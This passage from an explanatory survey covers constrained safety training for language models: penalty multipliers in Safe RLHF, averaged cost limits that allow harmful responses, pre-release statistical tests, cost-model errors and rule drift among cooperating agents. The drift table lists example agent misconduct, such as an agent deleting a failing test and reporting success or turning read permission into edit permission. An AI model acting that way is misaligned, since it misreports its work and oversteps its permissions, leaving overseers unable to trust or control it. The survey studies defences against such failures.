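A comparison with fixed penalty weights better isolates the effect of the multiplier. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adaptive multiplier. The comparison used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, as the judge. A finer search between 0.5 and 5 might have narrowed the difference. The result still agrees with Ramirez and colleagues' finding that a fixed weight was hard to tune for classifiers.

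The experiments cover only single prompts and responses. A user who splits a harmful request over several messages is outside their scope.

### What an average allows on one prompt

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe a weakness they call safety compensation. Suppose a model answers two prompts, and the responses have costs of −10 and 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets an average limit of zero, but a user who sends only the second prompt gets a harmful response every time.

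Markov's inequality limits how often a robot can have very bad episodes, but it doesn't apply here because costs can be negative. If every safe response has a cost of −10 and every harmful one a cost of 5, two thirds of responses can be harmful without the average cost exceeding a limit of zero.

The scale of the cost model makes this worse. Lowering one response's cost from −2 to −10 reduces its predicted chance of being harmful from 12% to almost nothing. Another response's cost can then rise from −3 to 5, and its predicted chance of being harmful from 5% to 99%, without changing the average cost. A limit on the average predicted probability of harm would prevent this exchange, because a probability can't go below zero, but the limit would still permit some harmful responses.

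Peng and colleagues also observed the problem in training. They took a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit didn't make it safer, because the algorithm isn't designed to reduce cost any further once the average is below the limit.

Their method, RePO, counts only costs above zero. In the example with two prompts, the average excess is 2.5 instead of −2.5, so the multiplier rises. In each batch, safe responses affect only the reward objective, while unsafe ones also add a penalty. This is like counting only the excess when adding up a robot's violations. Peng and colleagues report that RePO outperformed strong existing methods on Alpaca-7B and on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

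Peng and colleagues prove that their formula is equivalent to a limit on every response, but the equivalence requires the multiplier to grow without bound whenever any harmful response remains possible, and training stops long before that. They therefore claim better safety on nearly all prompts, and say that a model safe on every prompt is extremely hard to find, if one exists.

### Testing the average before release

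Safe RLHF doesn't say how likely the finished model is to meet even the average limit on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test for this. They set some prompts aside before training. The model trains under a limit that includes a safety margin, and the program then measures its costs on the held-out prompts and computes an upper bound:

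$$U=\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here C̄ is the average cost over m held-out responses, s is their standard deviation, and t depends on the required confidence. If U is above the limit, the program returns "No Solution Found" instead of a new model, and the developer can keep using the old model.

Suppose the average cost is −0.3, the standard deviation is 4, the limit is 0 and the required confidence is 95%. With 1,000 held-out responses, the upper bound on the average cost is −0.09 and the model passes. With 100, the bound is 0.36 and the same model fails. If the costs follow a bell curve, about 47% of this model's responses have a cost above zero. The test can therefore show with high confidence that the average cost is acceptable even when almost half of the responses are predicted to be harmful.

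The guarantee also covers only one attempt. A developer who keeps training new models until one passes takes up to a 5% risk of a false pass each time, so the overall risk grows with the number of attempts.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They report that it returned safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods. "Safe" again refers to the average predicted cost.

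Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons between responses, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF also uses. Comparisons can show that one response is worse than another, but not whether either is acceptable. If the cost model added 3 to every cost, it would fit the comparisons equally well, but a language model that previously passed the test might fail. A developer therefore has to calibrate the limit with other evidence, such as human labels on a sample of responses.

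Other recent methods mostly change how they trade off help against harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty in place of the learned multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates a response. The same paper describes two further successors. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, which addresses the weakness of averages more directly.

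### When the cost model is wrong

These limits all apply to predicted harm. A cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.8% of test responses as safe or harmful. The first round's cost model had reached 95.6% accuracy, but the second round's reached only 84.5%, after the researchers added red-teaming prompts. Prompts written to get around a model's defences may also make its responses harder for the cost model to judge.

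Suppose, as a rough illustration, that half of a model's responses are harmful, and that the cost model misclassifies 14% of the harmful responses and 14% of the harmless ones. If a filter blocked every response classified as harmful, 14% of the remaining responses would be harmful. Training could raise that share, because a harmful answer that the cost model misses can still earn a high reward for being helpful.

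The final rate of 2.45% in *Safe RLHF* is much lower than that. The model may have learned a general habit of refusing, even in cases that the cost model got wrong, or most of the errors may have concerned borderline responses. The human check is good evidence that these errors didn't invalidate the result, but it would not reveal harms outside the 14 categories, since the same categories guided the training labels.

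The statistical test of Chittepu and colleagues can't detect errors of this kind because it uses the cost model's scores. Using more held-out prompts only makes the estimate of the average predicted cost more precise.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, offer a framework for objectives that may be misspecified. The policy has to do well against an imagined opponent who picks the worst objective from a given set:

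$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\xi\in\Xi}\;f_\xi(\rho_\pi)$$

Here ρ is the occupancy measure of the policy π, f is the quantity to minimise, and ξ is a parameter that the opponent chooses from the set Ξ. An ordinary constrained problem is a special case, in which ξ is the multiplier and f is −R + ξ(C − d). Ξ has to contain a multiplier high enough to enforce the limit. The two-action robot needed a multiplier of 2, so if Ξ stopped at 1.5, the robot would take the fast action every time.

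Liu and colleagues' experiment on language models tests only this special case. They trained Pythia-70m, a very small model, with a limit of zero and five random seeds. The reward and cost models came from the Safe RLHF project and stayed fixed. The objective fell steadily and then levelled off, so training converged in this case. They did not report how often the model gave harmful responses. They also did not train with one cost model and test with another, so the experiment gives no evidence of robustness to a wrong cost.

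Their convergence theorem also does not cover the experiment, because it requires the objective to be strongly concave in ξ, meaning that it curves downwards, and −R + ξ(C − d) is a straight line in ξ. The opponent's best choice therefore jumps from one end of the allowed range to the other when the cost crosses the limit, like the robot that alternated between its two actions. With their settings, the multiplier can rise by 5 in one round if the average cost is one unit above the limit.

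A designer could apply the framework to errors in the cost model by letting the opponent choose the cost function. If the model might underestimate the cost of any response by up to 0.5, the opponent adds 0.5 to every predicted cost, which is equivalent to lowering the limit from 0 to −0.5. This works for small errors of known size. But if the model scores a type of harm at −6 and the correct score is 3, the margin of 9 needed to cover the error would rule out almost any useful answer.

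### Rules that get lost between agents

A cost model that scores only the final response also misses earlier steps. This matters when several language-model agents share a task, because they exchange messages, write to a common memory and use tools. Suppose one agent sends a patient's full record to another, which writes a summary without any private details. The summary has a low cost, but the record has already gone to an agent that shouldn't have it.

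Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call the general problem constraint drift. A rule that was clear at the start loses its force as agents summarise, delegate and act. They name five types, and their experiments cover two of them:

| Type of drift | Example in a team of coding agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | "Do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" | Not tested |
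| Authority | Permission to read a file becomes permission to edit it | Not tested |
| Information flow | A secret access key ends up in an internal message | Replay of recorded runs |
| Accountability | The log doesn't show why an agent was allowed to delete a file | Replay of recorded runs |
| Utility-induced | An agent deletes a failing test and reports success | Not tested |

The recorded runs come from AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy in teams of language-model agents. Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 of them, from healthcare, finance, law and business, and compared a filter on the final answer with CSG Lite, which also checks and redacts internal messages and memory. The table gives the share of runs with a leak:

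| Condition | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Either internal channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Filter on the final answer | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| CSG Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 4.6% |

The second row is the most important because a safety measure based on final answers would show a leak in 2.9% of runs, while private information leaked internally in more than two thirds. The improvement in the third row is less surprising, since CSG Lite filters channels that the other method does not. It would have been better to compare CSG Lite with a simple filter on all three channels, which would have shown whether the rest of its design adds anything.

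The evidence on accountability is weaker. CSG Lite recorded 19,916 events, against 1,556 for the output filter, but its total is exactly four per run, which probably reflects how the program keeps its log. The replay also can't show how agents would react to redacted messages. They might ask for the missing information again, send it by another route or fail at the task.

Li and colleagues also searched for the best redaction rule. A run counted as admissible if at most 2% of forbidden information got through and its log was intact. Redacting everything made every run admissible but removed all the permitted content from the final answers. The best rule kept all of that content, and 98.3% of the test runs under it were admissible. The search didn't involve training any agents.

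The larger proposal from Li and colleagues, Constraint State Governance, remains untested. Each rule would become a signed record with a scope and an expiry date, and a program would check every critical action against the current records before an agent carried it out. In a coding team, one agent could edit the login module, but a command to delete its tests would fail the check. Like the action filters for robots, this approach depends on correctly predicting what an action will do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the program may miss side effects and that many human instructions are too vague to turn into such records.

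They also propose a form of reinforcement learning that compares runs on usefulness only if they break no rules. Each permitted run's score is the number of standard deviations its usefulness is above or below the average for permitted runs. A run that breaks a rule gets a penalty proportional to the size of the breach. With a penalty weight of 1, a permitted run one standard deviation below average scores −1, while a run that misses a requirement by 0.01 scores −0.01. Learning would then discourage the permitted run a hundred times as strongly as the one that broke a rule. Adding a large fixed penalty for any breach would correct this.

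### Use by large developers

Dai, Peng, Chittepu, Liu and their colleagues trained language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, so their results come from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues write that by 2023 OpenAI, for GPT-4, and Anthropic had described using red-teaming prompts during RLHF. They also cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of combining several models of human preference using weights that developers adjust by hand.

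The first practice changes the data and the second applies a fixed penalty, so neither trains the model under an explicit cost limit. These accounts are three years old and don't show whether any frontier developer trains with such a limit in late 2026. A developer may also test a finished model against a threshold before releasing it. That limits the release decision, but the model may still have learned from a single combined reward.
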